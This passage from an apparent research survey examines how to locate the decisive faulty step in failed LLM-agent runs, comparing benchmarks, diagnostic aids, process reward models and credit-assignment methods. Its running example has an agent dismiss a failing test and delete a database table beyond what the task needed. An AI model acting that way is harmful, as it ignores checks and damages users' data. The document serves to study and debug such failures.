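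The wording of a planted error can also reveal which step contains it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a classifier that scores each step separately by its words. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. In 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents, it found 95% of the planted errors using only the agent's written reasoning.

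In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. A reader should need that earlier step to recognise the mistake, but the classifier recognised it without that step. It relied most on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". The mistakes may be unusually explicit in the planted errors, or the added instruction may change how the agent writes, but Xu and Gao could not tell which. In either case, these errors differ from the billing agent's note, which reads like any other note.

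In ALFAgent's runs, the written reasoning stops right after the planted error, which is a second giveaway. Models without special training did not seem to exploit it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% of the errors, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points after the same change. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a trained tool can diagnose failures.

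Tests on natural failures support this. Duan and colleagues trained a tool that ranks steps by the words and word fragments in them. It found 90.9% of the errors in the text runs of Who&When Pro, but only 27.1% in 218 natural failures from the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The natural runs were also harder in other ways. They averaged 27 steps, and the tool had far fewer examples to learn from.

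A benchmark called AFTraj contains both kinds of failure, and Xu and Gao compared several methods on it.

| Method | Planted errors found (of 108) | Natural errors found (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier reading one step's words | 66% | 20% |
| Trained probe on a small model's activations | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no special training | 64% | 55% |

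The probe is the best method on planted errors, but both untrained models beat it on natural ones. The type of task may partly explain this, because every coding failure is planted and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of tasks. Among the 68 failures on agentic tasks, the probe's advantage on planted errors shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, which could be due to chance.

Planted errors look like a poor substitute for natural ones when training a tool or testing a trained one. The case against them is weaker for untrained models, since GPT-4.1 was no better at finding planted errors than natural ones. But a run that would have succeeded without the planted error probably contains fewer other mistakes than a natural failure, so a reader has fewer candidates to choose among.

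### When several answers count

Part of the error rate on natural failures comes from the labels, because experts often disagree about the decisive step. A model that disagrees with a label may still have a defensible answer. MP-Bench therefore accepts any step that at least one expert marked. Models did well by this standard, which In and colleagues take as evidence that single-answer benchmarks understate models' ability.

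That is probably partly right, but accepting more answers also makes guessing easier. If experts accept 4 of the 12 steps in the billing run, a random choice is right a third of the time. Models' scores on such a benchmark need to be compared with random guessing under the same rules.

Partial credit can hide the problem too. In a benchmark called Aegis, a model has to name every agent at fault, and the usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of accused agents who were at fault) with recall (the share of agents at fault whom the model accused):

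F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 50.0% at naming the agents at fault. Blaming every agent scored 49.2%, although a developer who did that would still have to check all of them. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 was correct in 20.7% of conversations and blaming every agent was correct in 1.5%.

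## Which aids help a reader of the transcript find the step?

A model that reads a transcript unaided has to remember the task's rules, notice the mistakes, work out which ones mattered and choose between them. Researchers have built aids that take over part of this work. The fairest way to test an aid is to give the same model the same failed runs with and without it. Many published tests are so small that a gain of several percentage points amounts to only one or two runs.

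### Checking each step against written rules

AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues built alongside their benchmark of 115 failures, gives the reader a list of broken rules. It works in these stages:

1. A model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the organisation's written policy if there is one, and turns them into checks that apply to any run.
2. The model adds checks for this particular run, based on the request and on what has happened so far.
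3. AgentRx applies each check at the steps where it is relevant. Some checks are ordinary code, and a language model judges the rest.
4. AgentRx logs every violation with its step number and the evidence.
5. A judge, also a language model, reads the transcript and the log. It names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and it may overrule the log.

In one run, a shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a check that counted the options in the tool's output and found the agent's number was wrong. In the billing run, a rule about backups would catch the deletion at step 9. The reversed exchange rates are harder to catch, because a check on the note would need the second configuration file, which the agent never opened.

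Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx, which gives the judge a log, with a judge that had detailed instructions but no log. On 29 customer-service runs, the log raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 32.2% to 47.1%. When the judge chose the step first and the type of error afterwards, accuracy reached 54.0%, or about six more runs correct than without the log. All six ways they tried of using the log on these runs improved accuracy, by between 5 and 22 points. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

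The log did not help much elsewhere. On 42 very short runs by an agent that investigates faults in cloud services, the judge already found 80.9% of the steps without it. On 44 runs by Magentic-One, the log lowered accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0%. Barke and colleagues suggest that long transcripts make it harder to write good checks, and that false alarms can mislead the judge. The customer-service tasks were also the only ones with a written policy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on those tasks the checks written for each run helped slightly more than the general ones.

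### Following each error to see what became of it

Most errors in a failed run do no lasting harm, so a reader could save effort by ruling those out. TrajDebug, a diagnostic tool by Qi and colleagues, does this by tracking each error through the rest of the run.

TrajDebug prepares three versions of every step: one with nearly all the detail, a summary and a bare outline. To check a step, it gives a model that step in detail, summaries of the two before it and outlines of everything earlier. If the model flags the step as wrong, it must quote both the mistaken claim or decision and the passage that it contradicts. TrajDebug discards any report without both quotations, and it counts reports that quote the same contradicted passage as one error.

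A model then decides whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error affected the outcome, for example by causing an irreversible change or breaking a requirement.

| | Affected the outcome | No visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never corrected it | Keep as a suspect | Discard |
| Agent corrected it | Keep if the repair used over half the run | Discard |

Finally, a model chooses among the remaining suspect steps rather than simply taking the earliest, which may not explain the failure. Suppose an agent spends most of a run recovering from a wrong file path and then makes an unrelated mistake in its answer. The path error caused the failure only if the lost time kept the agent from avoiding or fixing the later mistake.

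Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested the earliest-suspect rule with a method that gives every step a score. On the short runs of Who&When, the highest-scoring step was the marked one 39.2% of the time. The earliest of the five highest-scoring steps was right only 21.2% of the time. On a larger collection called Correct-Error, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 4.5%. A list of suspects nearly always includes something from the start of the run. If k suspects fall at random among n steps, the average position of the earliest is:

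(n + 1) / (k + 1)

With five suspected steps in a ten-step run, that is about step 1.8, but the marked step in these short runs is the fourth on average.

TrajDebug requires quotations, which prevents vague diagnoses but can also lead it to pick a step after the actual error. In the billing run, the first conflict a model could quote is the failing test at step 5, so TrajDebug would probably pick that step instead of the note.

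Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on 869 failed runs from seven datasets, using the model Qwen3-235B. It was more accurate than plain reading by the same model on all seven, raising average accuracy from 25.7% to 34.1%. In total, it found the marked step in about 80 more runs.

Much of this gain may come from the shortened versions of the steps. The plain reader received long transcripts with part of the text cut off. When Qi and colleagues made TrajDebug use the same cut-off text, its accuracy on customer-service runs fell from 52.8% to 20.0%, far below plain reading's 42.8%. They do not report plain reading of the shortened transcript, which would be the most informative comparison. Tracking what became of each error also seems to help, because removing that stage lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on customer service and 8.1 on coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, gets much of the same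 benefit without any aid, averaging 31.3% by plain reading.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses helped an agent retry tasks it had failed, by giving it written feedback on those attempts. Its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TrajDebug's feedback and to 87.3% with feedback from plain reading. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is about four tasks in 264. They do not report how often the agent succeeded on a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from trying again.

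### Mapping which step relied on which

A reader who traces the source of the information in the faulty code at step 4 of the billing run will reach the note at step 3. Two methods have a model map such links between steps before it chooses a step.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of everything in the transcript that looks slightly wrong. A model then links an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses these links to provisionally choose the step where the trajectory went wrong.

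DCFA then checks the suspect and its neighbours on the map by imagining corrections. A model writes a corrected version of the whole run. For each step i, DCFA joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, and a model predicts the final answer. S(i) is the similarity in meaning between that predicted answer and the true one. The credit for correcting step i is:

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

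One team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in the obscure language Unlambda. The correct answer was a backtick, but the team answered "k". At step 8, the browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's symbols. The agent in charge passed them on at step 9, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution. DCFA chose step 12 because correcting it improved the predicted answer the most.

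This way of giving credit seems to favour late steps. In the billing run, correcting steps 1 to 3 would still leave the original step 4, with its faulty code. If the model takes that code at face value, the service still converts money wrongly, and correcting the note earns no credit. DCFA also needs the true answer, which an investigator may not have.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes EMFA, a method that starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information used there back to its sources. A model then goes forward through the same steps and marks where a mistake enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Each search supplies at most two suspect steps, and a model judges which one, if corrected, would have saved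 the run.

Both methods report large gains on Who&When.

| Method | Short runs (126) | Long runs (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reading, average of six models | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| DCFA, same six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| Plain reading, GPT-4o | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The plain readers here saw the whole log at once. When the same six models read step by step, they scored 27.7% on short runs and 13.5% on long ones, which reduces DCFA's advantage on long runs to about four of the 58. The imagined corrections added only about two percentage points on short runs and two runs on long ones, while raising the time per diagnosis from 32 seconds to 300.

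EMFA included a useful control in which a model picked the suspects without the maps and the final check stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 29.4% on short runs and 19.0% on long ones, so the maps seem to help on this dataset. But EMFA worked better with GPT-4o than with three newer models, which scored about 40% on short runs, so its prompts may suit GPT-4o unusually well. It also has built-in rules for assigning blame, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, and these may match the judgments of Who&When's annotators better than other people's.

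Current models find the marked step in about half of the short runs by reading the transcript without aids, matching the accuracy of EMFA with GPT-4o. Whether a map would make them more accurate is still unknown.

### Comparing a run with other failures

Developers usually have many runs they know failed, but few with the faulty step marked. SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, uses the unmarked failures for comparison. It relies on most steps in a failed run being ordinary.

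A small open model reads every step in a collection of failed runs. SOAP averages the model's activations over each step, which gives a list of numbers, or vector, v_t. It then finds the main directions in which these vectors vary and keeps a band C of them. Ordinary steps tend to line up with this band more strongly than decisive errors do, so a step gets a high score if it lines up weakly:

q(t) = (1/|C|) Σ (v_t · u_c)²

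S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε)

Here u_c is one of the directions in the band, the sum runs over all of them, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The steps after a mistake can look stranger than the mistake itself, because the agent is working from bad information. SOAP therefore passes some of their score back to the steps they drew on. It estimates these links from the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model uses each earlier passage when it processes a later one:

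S′(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by each one's attention to step i, and γ sets how much of B(i) to add. In one run, the highest initial score went to the final turn, which only repeated a wrong answer. After the adjustment, SOAP chose a step four turns earlier, where an agent had misread the structure of a program.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the marked step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. The same model found it in 17.5% and 11.5% by reading the transcript. SOAP also beat plain reading on Correct-Error and on two sets of runs from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. However, a model this small is poor at finding the step by reading, and current large models that read the transcript score close to SOAP on the short runs.

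SOAP also needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the marked steps in a fifth of each dataset to choose the band, the layers of the model and γ. On short Who&When runs, before any scores were passed back, using the chosen band found 39.2% of the marked steps, while using every direction found 12.2%, no better than guessing. They chose the settings for these runs using about 25 labelled examples and tested them on 63. Passing scores back added 8.5 points on these runs but only 0.4 on Correct-Error.

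A score can give a developer a short list of steps to read, though it gives no explanation. Duan and colleagues trained a tool that ranks steps by their wording. Its three top-ranked steps included the marked step in 77.8% of the short Who&When runs, while the first three steps of each run included it in 51.6%.

### Keeping a fuller record

All these aids depend on what the log contains. Who&When records each agent's output, but not the exact instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that this omission makes it impossible to identify the responsible step reliably in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that also records each agent's input and the system's design and settings.

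| What the model could read | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete record | 28% |
| Without the system's design and settings | 21% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 18% |
| Outputs only | 16% |

A second kind of reader, an agent that could search the record and open parts of it as needed, scored 17% with only the outputs and 30% with the complete record.

Part of this gain comes from how the benchmark assigns blame. When one agent invents a fact and another fails to catch it, the benchmark attributes the failure to the second agent if catching such errors was its job. A reader who has not seen the agents' instructions may not know whose job it was. The annotators also had the complete record, so a reader with less information was bound to agree with them less often. The result still matters to developers, because recording the inputs takes little effort compared with an expert's diagnosis.

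The benchmark also includes working copies of the systems, so an investigator can restart a run to test a suspicion. With a working copy, average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% when the reader knew the correct answer to the task, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when the reader did not. These gains amount to six and three runs out of 220, so they may be due to chance.

A working copy can help even if nobody restarts the run. In the billing case, an investigator with access to the service could open the second configuration file, which is missing from even the most complete transcript, and see that the note was wrong.

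### Searching many transcripts at once

A developer with thousands of transcripts usually starts by looking for patterns. Two tools for this are Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. A user might ask whether the agent ever dismissed a failing test, and a model then checks each transcript and returns the relevant passages. Grouping similar passages can show whether the behaviour takes a few common forms.

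Failure taxonomies, which are fixed lists of error types, make such patterns easier to count. MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), has 14 types, which cover system design, coordination between agents and checking of the work. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) marks and classifies the individual errors in 148 runs. Barke and colleagues used nine types of their own and found that misread tool output accounted for about a third of the critical failures in two of their three systems.

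An error label does not locate the cause, because the same type of error can occur several times in a run. "Misread tool output" fits the billing agent's reversed note and arguably its dismissal of the failing test. "Incomplete verification" fits almost the whole run. Either label could also describe a mistake that the agent later fixed.

When Barke and colleagues gave the judge a checklist of their error types without the log of violations, its accuracy did not change on the customer-service or Magentic-One runs, and it got one more run right on the cloud-service faults. Knowing the step may help more with choosing the type of error. In runs with planted errors, Duan and colleagues identified the agent, step and type of error correctly 77.5% of the time when their classifier read only the selected step, and 69.3% of the time when it read the whole transcript with the same steps selected.

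Counting errors in failed runs can also mislead if nobody counts them in successful ones. If agents dismissed a failing test in 40% of failures and 38% of successes, the habit would explain very little. Even a large difference might arise because failed runs were longer and gave agents more chances to make the mistake.

### A gain that disappeared

Zhao and colleagues found a problem of this kind in CatchBench while testing whether a program could tell failed runs from successful ones, a simpler task than finding the faulty step. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

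When a program that used the size of a run was also given information about how the run's steps depended on one another, its AUC on 376 coding runs rose by 0.147. This looked like good evidence that the pattern of dependencies reveals failure.

The failed runs in this dataset were also shorter. The original program assumed that risk changed with length at a constant rate. If the true relationship is curved, some of the effect of length is left unexplained, and measures of dependency can partly reflect that remaining effect because they also vary with length. When Zhao and colleagues let risk follow a flexible curve, adding the dependency information changed the AUC by −0.005 (95% interval −0.026 to +0.015). The large benefit disappeared, though a small one is still possible. On 660 customer-service runs, where length did little to predict failure, the gain was smaller to begin with but hardly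 depended on the control, at 0.046 with the original and 0.045 with the flexible one.

A step's position in the run can mislead in the same way when the aim is to find the faulty step. Who&When does not record which steps relied on which, so Zhao and colleagues' structural methods had to assume that every step relied on all the earlier ones. Under that assumption, ranking steps by how much later work depends on them gives the same order as ranking them by position. DCFA and EMFA avoid this by having a model infer the links, but neither method's main comparison includes a rule based only on position. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested one, which favoured earlier steps among those with high scores. It reached 40.7% on short Who&When runs, compared with SOAP's 47.6%, a gap of about four runs.

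### Which gains hold up elsewhere?

The best test of an aid is whether it works for other researchers on other data. Qi and colleagues ran several methods, including CHIEF, with the same model on their seven datasets. CHIEF is an earlier method that, like DCFA, maps the causes of a failure.

| Dataset (failed runs) | Average length | Plain reading | AgentRx | CHIEF | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
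| Who&When, short (126) | 9 | 42% | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| General questions (49) | 29 | 33% | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Customer service (400) | 29 | 43% | 36% | 27% | 53% |
| Who&When, long (58) | 52 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Online shopping (50) | 52 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| Household text game (100) | 60 | 9% | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Coding (86) | 120 | 17% | 6% | 2% | 24% |

Each length is the total number of log entries, which for the long Who&When runs is higher than the number of model calls.

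AgentRx did worse than plain reading on customer service, the kind of task where Barke and colleagues had found their largest gain. It helped only on the long Who&When runs, although Barke and colleagues had found no benefit when they tested it on 44 of those runs. These results suggest that the gain depends heavily on the setting, but they do not directly contradict each other, because the two teams used different models and labelled different steps as the cause.

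CHIEF's results also vary between teams. The EMFA paper reports that it scored 45.6% on short Who&When runs and 29.3% on long ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on half of each set and got 25.9% on short runs and 14.9% on long ones. DCFA and EMFA have had no comparable test outside Who&When, and CHIEF's record suggests their gains would be smaller there.

TrajDebug has the broadest support. It improved on plain reading in all seven datasets, five of which came from other teams, but its developers ran the comparison and used only one model. SOAP also improved on plain reading in every dataset tested, but only with small models. Only one benchmark supports keeping fuller records, though there is reason to expect the result to hold, since a reader can't use information that nobody saved.

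No aid prevents accuracy from falling in long runs. When Qi and colleagues grouped runs by length, the accuracy of the other methods fell from 35–50% on the shortest runs to below 15% on the longest, while TrajDebug's stayed above 20%. Some decline is inevitable because a longer run has more steps to choose from. The kind of task also matters. Plain reading did better on coding runs of 120 steps than on household games half that long. On the coding runs, TrajDebug found the marked step in 21 of 86 cases, and plain reading found it in 15.

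The position of the mistake also matters. In the Magentic-One runs from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, accuracy was 52% for errors in the last third of a run and 8% for errors in the first third. Early mistakes in that system, such as a badly divided task, often had no visible effect until a later search failed.

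## Can process supervision and step-level credit assignment locate the error?

Developers who train language models have long wanted to know which steps in a solution were good, because a model learns slowly if the only feedback on a long solution is whether the answer was right. Process supervision trains or scores a model on each step of its work. Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the final result, an old problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it tries. Both approaches score every step, so a developer could look for the cause of a failure at the step with the worst score, but whether this works depends on what the score measures.

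### Step labels in mathematics

Process supervision of language models began with school mathematics, where a solution is a short list of steps that a qualified person can check. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on the steps with feedback on the final answer. Feedback on the final answer needed fewer labels and was enough to get answers right, but feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning also had to be sound.

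In the labeling process that *AutoPRM* (2024) describes, people read the problem, a standard solution and the model's solution, then look for the first significant error, which is a step that is incorrect or that makes the right solution unreachable unless someone revises it. Earlier steps count as correct and later ones as incorrect, so the labels for a whole solution record only the position of the first error. This definition combines two criteria that give different answers for agents, the first mistake and the first unrecoverable mistake. In a written proof, they usually identify the same step because each line builds on the one before and nothing in the outside world exposes a mistake.

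Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, applied the idea on a much larger scale at OpenAI. They trained a process reward model to score each step, using 800,000 human step labels, and used it to choose among many attempted solutions. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of a representative set of problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, which was significantly better than with supervision of answers alone. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also describes the method as good for alignment, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

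### Labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to produce them automatically. In Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, a model completes the solution K times from each step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer:

c(t) = (correct completions from step t) / K

In *MM-PRM* (2025), a step counts as reliable if continuations from it often succeed. The label c(t) therefore estimates how likely this particular model is to succeed after the step, which is the success chance from the billing example. A person labeling the same step would instead judge whether it is right.

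OmegaPRM, another method from 2024, uses binary search to look for the bad step. It completes the solution several times from the middle. If any completion succeeds, it searches the second half next, and otherwise the first. A solution of 32 steps needs five checks instead of 32. *PRO-Step* (2026) lists both methods among those that let researchers train process reward models on a larger scale.

On the billing run, this search would look for the last point from which the agent could still succeed. With unlimited completions, it would end at step 9, the deletion. A person following the human labelling rule would instead mark step 3, the reversed note. With only eight completions per check, the search could go wrong at its first check. The agent's chance of success after step 6 is 0.10, so all eight completions from there would fail 43% of the time, and the search would then continue in the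 first half of the run.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. It contains about 3,400 solutions, many of them to competition problems, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step or confirmed that there was none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the benchmark's F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones instead of precision and recall. A model that finds 40% of the first errors and approves 90% of the sound solutions scores 55%. A model that approves everything scores zero because it never finds an error.

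The first results were disappointing. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that the process reward models of the time usually failed on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and that they did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

Newer methods need fewer labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a scorer without step labels, and the scorer beats a judge built from the same base model on all four parts of ProcessBench. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) decides whether a step was correct by applying a threshold to the change in score between the end of the previous step and the end of that step. Like credit assignment, this treats an error as a fall in the expected result.

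*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a method that learns to find the first error from final results. The method labels the whole solution up to a given step, because it is unclear what "correct" would mean for a step that builds on a false one. In step 4 of the billing run, for example, the agent writes sound code from a bad note. Under the paper's definition, a solution that contains an error can never become correct again. That is reasonable for a proof, but an agent can read a failing test, go back to its note and repair it.

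### Scoring an agent's steps

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single agent action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from how the run ended. Agents also have to explore, so some steps, such as opening a page that turns out to be missing, are neither progress nor mistakes.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels each step +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated part of the task. Two experts independently labelled each of the 1,000 runs and agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps (kappa = 0.77).

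Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the runs. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs. In the billing run, for example, a model might flag no errors until the agent dismisses the failing test at step 5, then mark every step from there on as harmful. It would label 10 of the 12 steps correctly but miss the first error.

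The 65.8% also overstates how well models diagnose errors. Nearly half the runs had succeeded, and a model gets credit for finding no error where the experts found none. The runs were also short, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the task and the outcome. Models struggled particularly with neutral steps, which they often labelled as helpful. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of such a step may become clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use what it found.

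Rahman and colleagues labelled longer runs and used a stricter definition. In their benchmark, TRAVERSE, a step is an error only if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes something, so merely reading a file does not count.
- It is wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

The second condition keeps hindsight from influencing the labels, but the first excludes steps that can matter a great deal. Neither opening only one configuration file in the billing run nor the misleading file search in Shen and colleagues' matplotlib run could count as an error under the first condition. A scorer trained on these labels learns not to flag such steps.

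Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to score steps. It located the first mistake better than six much larger general models, none of which located it in more than a third of the runs. Scout worked on scientific tasks that were not in its training data. When Scout chose among an agent's attempts, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis.

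These gains show that Scout can tell better runs from worse ones, which is easier than finding the faulty step. The usual way to score a run, described in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), is to add up or average the scores of its steps. If a scorer gives step 5 of the billing run the low score that step 3 deserved, and gives step 3 the score that step 5 deserved, the run's score stays the same. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) rates each finished coding run against a list of criteria instead of scoring its steps. Its score can show which of two failed runs came closer to the faulty code, but not where either went wrong.

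Fan and colleagues' results suggest that it still matters how a scorer treats the consequences of an error. In their test, models chose among eight attempts at each web research question. When DeepSeek-V3.2 used extended reasoning, adding step labels to its judgement of the outcome raised success from 56.6% to 64.2%, about four more questions. When it judged each step independently, without carrying earlier errors forward, success was only 50.9%. Without extended reasoning, independent judgements did slightly better, at 52.8% compared with 49.1%.

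Trained step scorers have done poorly at identifying the erroneous step on Who&When. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested two of them with Qwen3.5-9B. *StepFinder* (2026), which learns from runs with planted errors and picks the step with the highest error score, found 15.9% of the labeled error steps in short runs and 13.3% in long ones. OAT, which learns how successful runs develop and looks for departures from that pattern, found 16.7% and 10.1%. Qwen3.5-9B did about as well without this training when it read the whole transcript.

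### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning offers a more precise way to describe the harm a step does. A state s is the agent's situation at some point, including what it has read and the condition of its files. The value V(s) is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, V(s) is the chance of success.

Q(s, a) is the success chance once the agent has taken action a, averaged over what the environment might do in response. The advantage A(s, a) compares that with the average over everything the agent might have done:

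V(s) = Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. A negative advantage means that the action was worse than what this agent does on average in that state.

If we assume the environment behaves predictably, the advantage of each mistake in the billing run is the change in the chance of success. At step 3, it is 0.35 − 0.66 = −0.31. The next table adds the advantage of the correct action, assuming the agent either makes the mistake or gets the step right. The other two columns follow from the success chances in the earlier examples.

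| Step | Advantage of the mistake | Advantage of the correct action | How often the agent makes the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, opens one file of two | −0.04 | +0.05 | 56% |
| 3, reverses the rates | −0.31 | +0.14 | 31% |
| 5, dismisses the test | −0.23 | +0.35 | 60% |
| 9, deletes the table | −0.10 | +0.05 | 33% |

The largest drop in value happens at step 3, well before the point of no return at step 9, when the value was already low. Step 5 is where the correct action would have improved most on the agent's usual behaviour. Even someone who knew every value exactly would have to decide which of these steps to call the error.

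In a less predictable environment, the change in value also includes luck. Suppose an agent searches a sensible website and the site happens to be down. Its success chance falls, although the search was a reasonable thing to try. The advantage leaves this out, because it averages over the site being up or down:

V(after) − V(before) = A(s, a) + luck

An investigator who looks only for the largest drop may therefore blame the agent for a broken website.

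### How training divides the credit

One traditional approach to training estimates V(s) with a separate value model. Several current methods avoid this by comparing runs. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each run's reward R with the group's:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) criticises GRPO for giving every step of a run the same credit. If seven of ten billing runs succeed, each step of a failed run gets (0 − 0.7) / 0.46, or about −1.5, including the step of reading the bug report. Training can still work, because reading the bug report also appears in the successful runs and earns positive credit there. But these values cannot be used to distinguish between steps within one failed run.

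*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a finer method, GiGPO. It looks for moments when several runs were in the same state and compares the results of the different actions taken from there. For example, several agents using an online shop may reach the same page of results, where one clicks "Next Page" and never finds the product. *ARLArena* (2026) gives the combined formula, in which ω sets the weight of the step's own credit:

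A = A(run) + ω × A(step)

Suppose ten billing runs are in the same state after the agent has opened one file. Four agents reverse the rates in their notes, and one of them later catches the mistake and succeeds. Six agents note the rates correctly, and five of them succeed. The overall success rate is 0.6. Without the scaling, runs with reversed rates average 0.35 below this and runs with correct rates average 0.23 above it, so the comparison identifies reversing the rates as the harmful action.

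But GiGPO gives each step credit according to how its own run ended. The agent that reversed the rates and recovered gets +0.4 for its note, while the agent that noted the rates correctly but failed, perhaps because it later deleted the table, gets −0.6. Over many runs these errors average out, and the model learns to write the note correctly. Someone who used the same numbers to diagnose the failed run would blame a correct step.

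The comparison is also hard to make in long tasks, because two runs are seldom in exactly the same state, as *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) points out. According to *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a step gets no signal if it has no match or if all the matching runs end the same way. Unusual mistakes are probably the least likely to have a match, although they may be what an investigator is looking for.

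Looser matching, based on what the agent currently sees, can group steps with different histories, as *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Two billing agents might see the same failing test, one after reversing the rates and the other after noting them correctly. Dismissing the test is much more harmful for the agent that reversed the rates.

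Several methods reduce these errors. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* compares each step with all the others and gives similar states more weight. *AdaStep* (2026) adjusts a step's credit according to how reliable its group's estimate is, and improves on GiGPO by up to 9.36 percentage points. *SPA-RL* (2025) instead learns to divide the final reward into contributions from each step, which raised success by an average of 2.5% over the previous best method on three benchmarks. These results show that step-level credit helps to train agents, but an agent can improve even if the credit is wrong in many individual runs.

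### Comparing a model with its earlier self

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores steps without training a scorer or running the agent again. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to take actions that tend to earn a reward, so if a trained model is less likely to take an action than it was before training, the action was probably poor.

The mathematics assumes that training rewards success and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, π_ref. The strength of the penalty is β. The best possible trained model, π*, then satisfies:

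π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score, which the paper calls the progress advantage:

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So the two models' probabilities are enough to calculate the advantage, even in an unpredictable environment. In this version, Q and V also include the penalty for later departures from the original model, so they are not exactly probabilities of success.

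Suppose the billing agent reversed the rates half the time before training and 31% of the time after. With β set to 1, the reversed note scores log(0.31 / 0.50), or −0.48, and the correct note scores +0.32. If training did not change how often the agent dismisses failing tests, that step scores zero however much damage it does. The formula is exact only if training found the best possible behaviour. The paper assumes that public models come close, which it says is hard to check.

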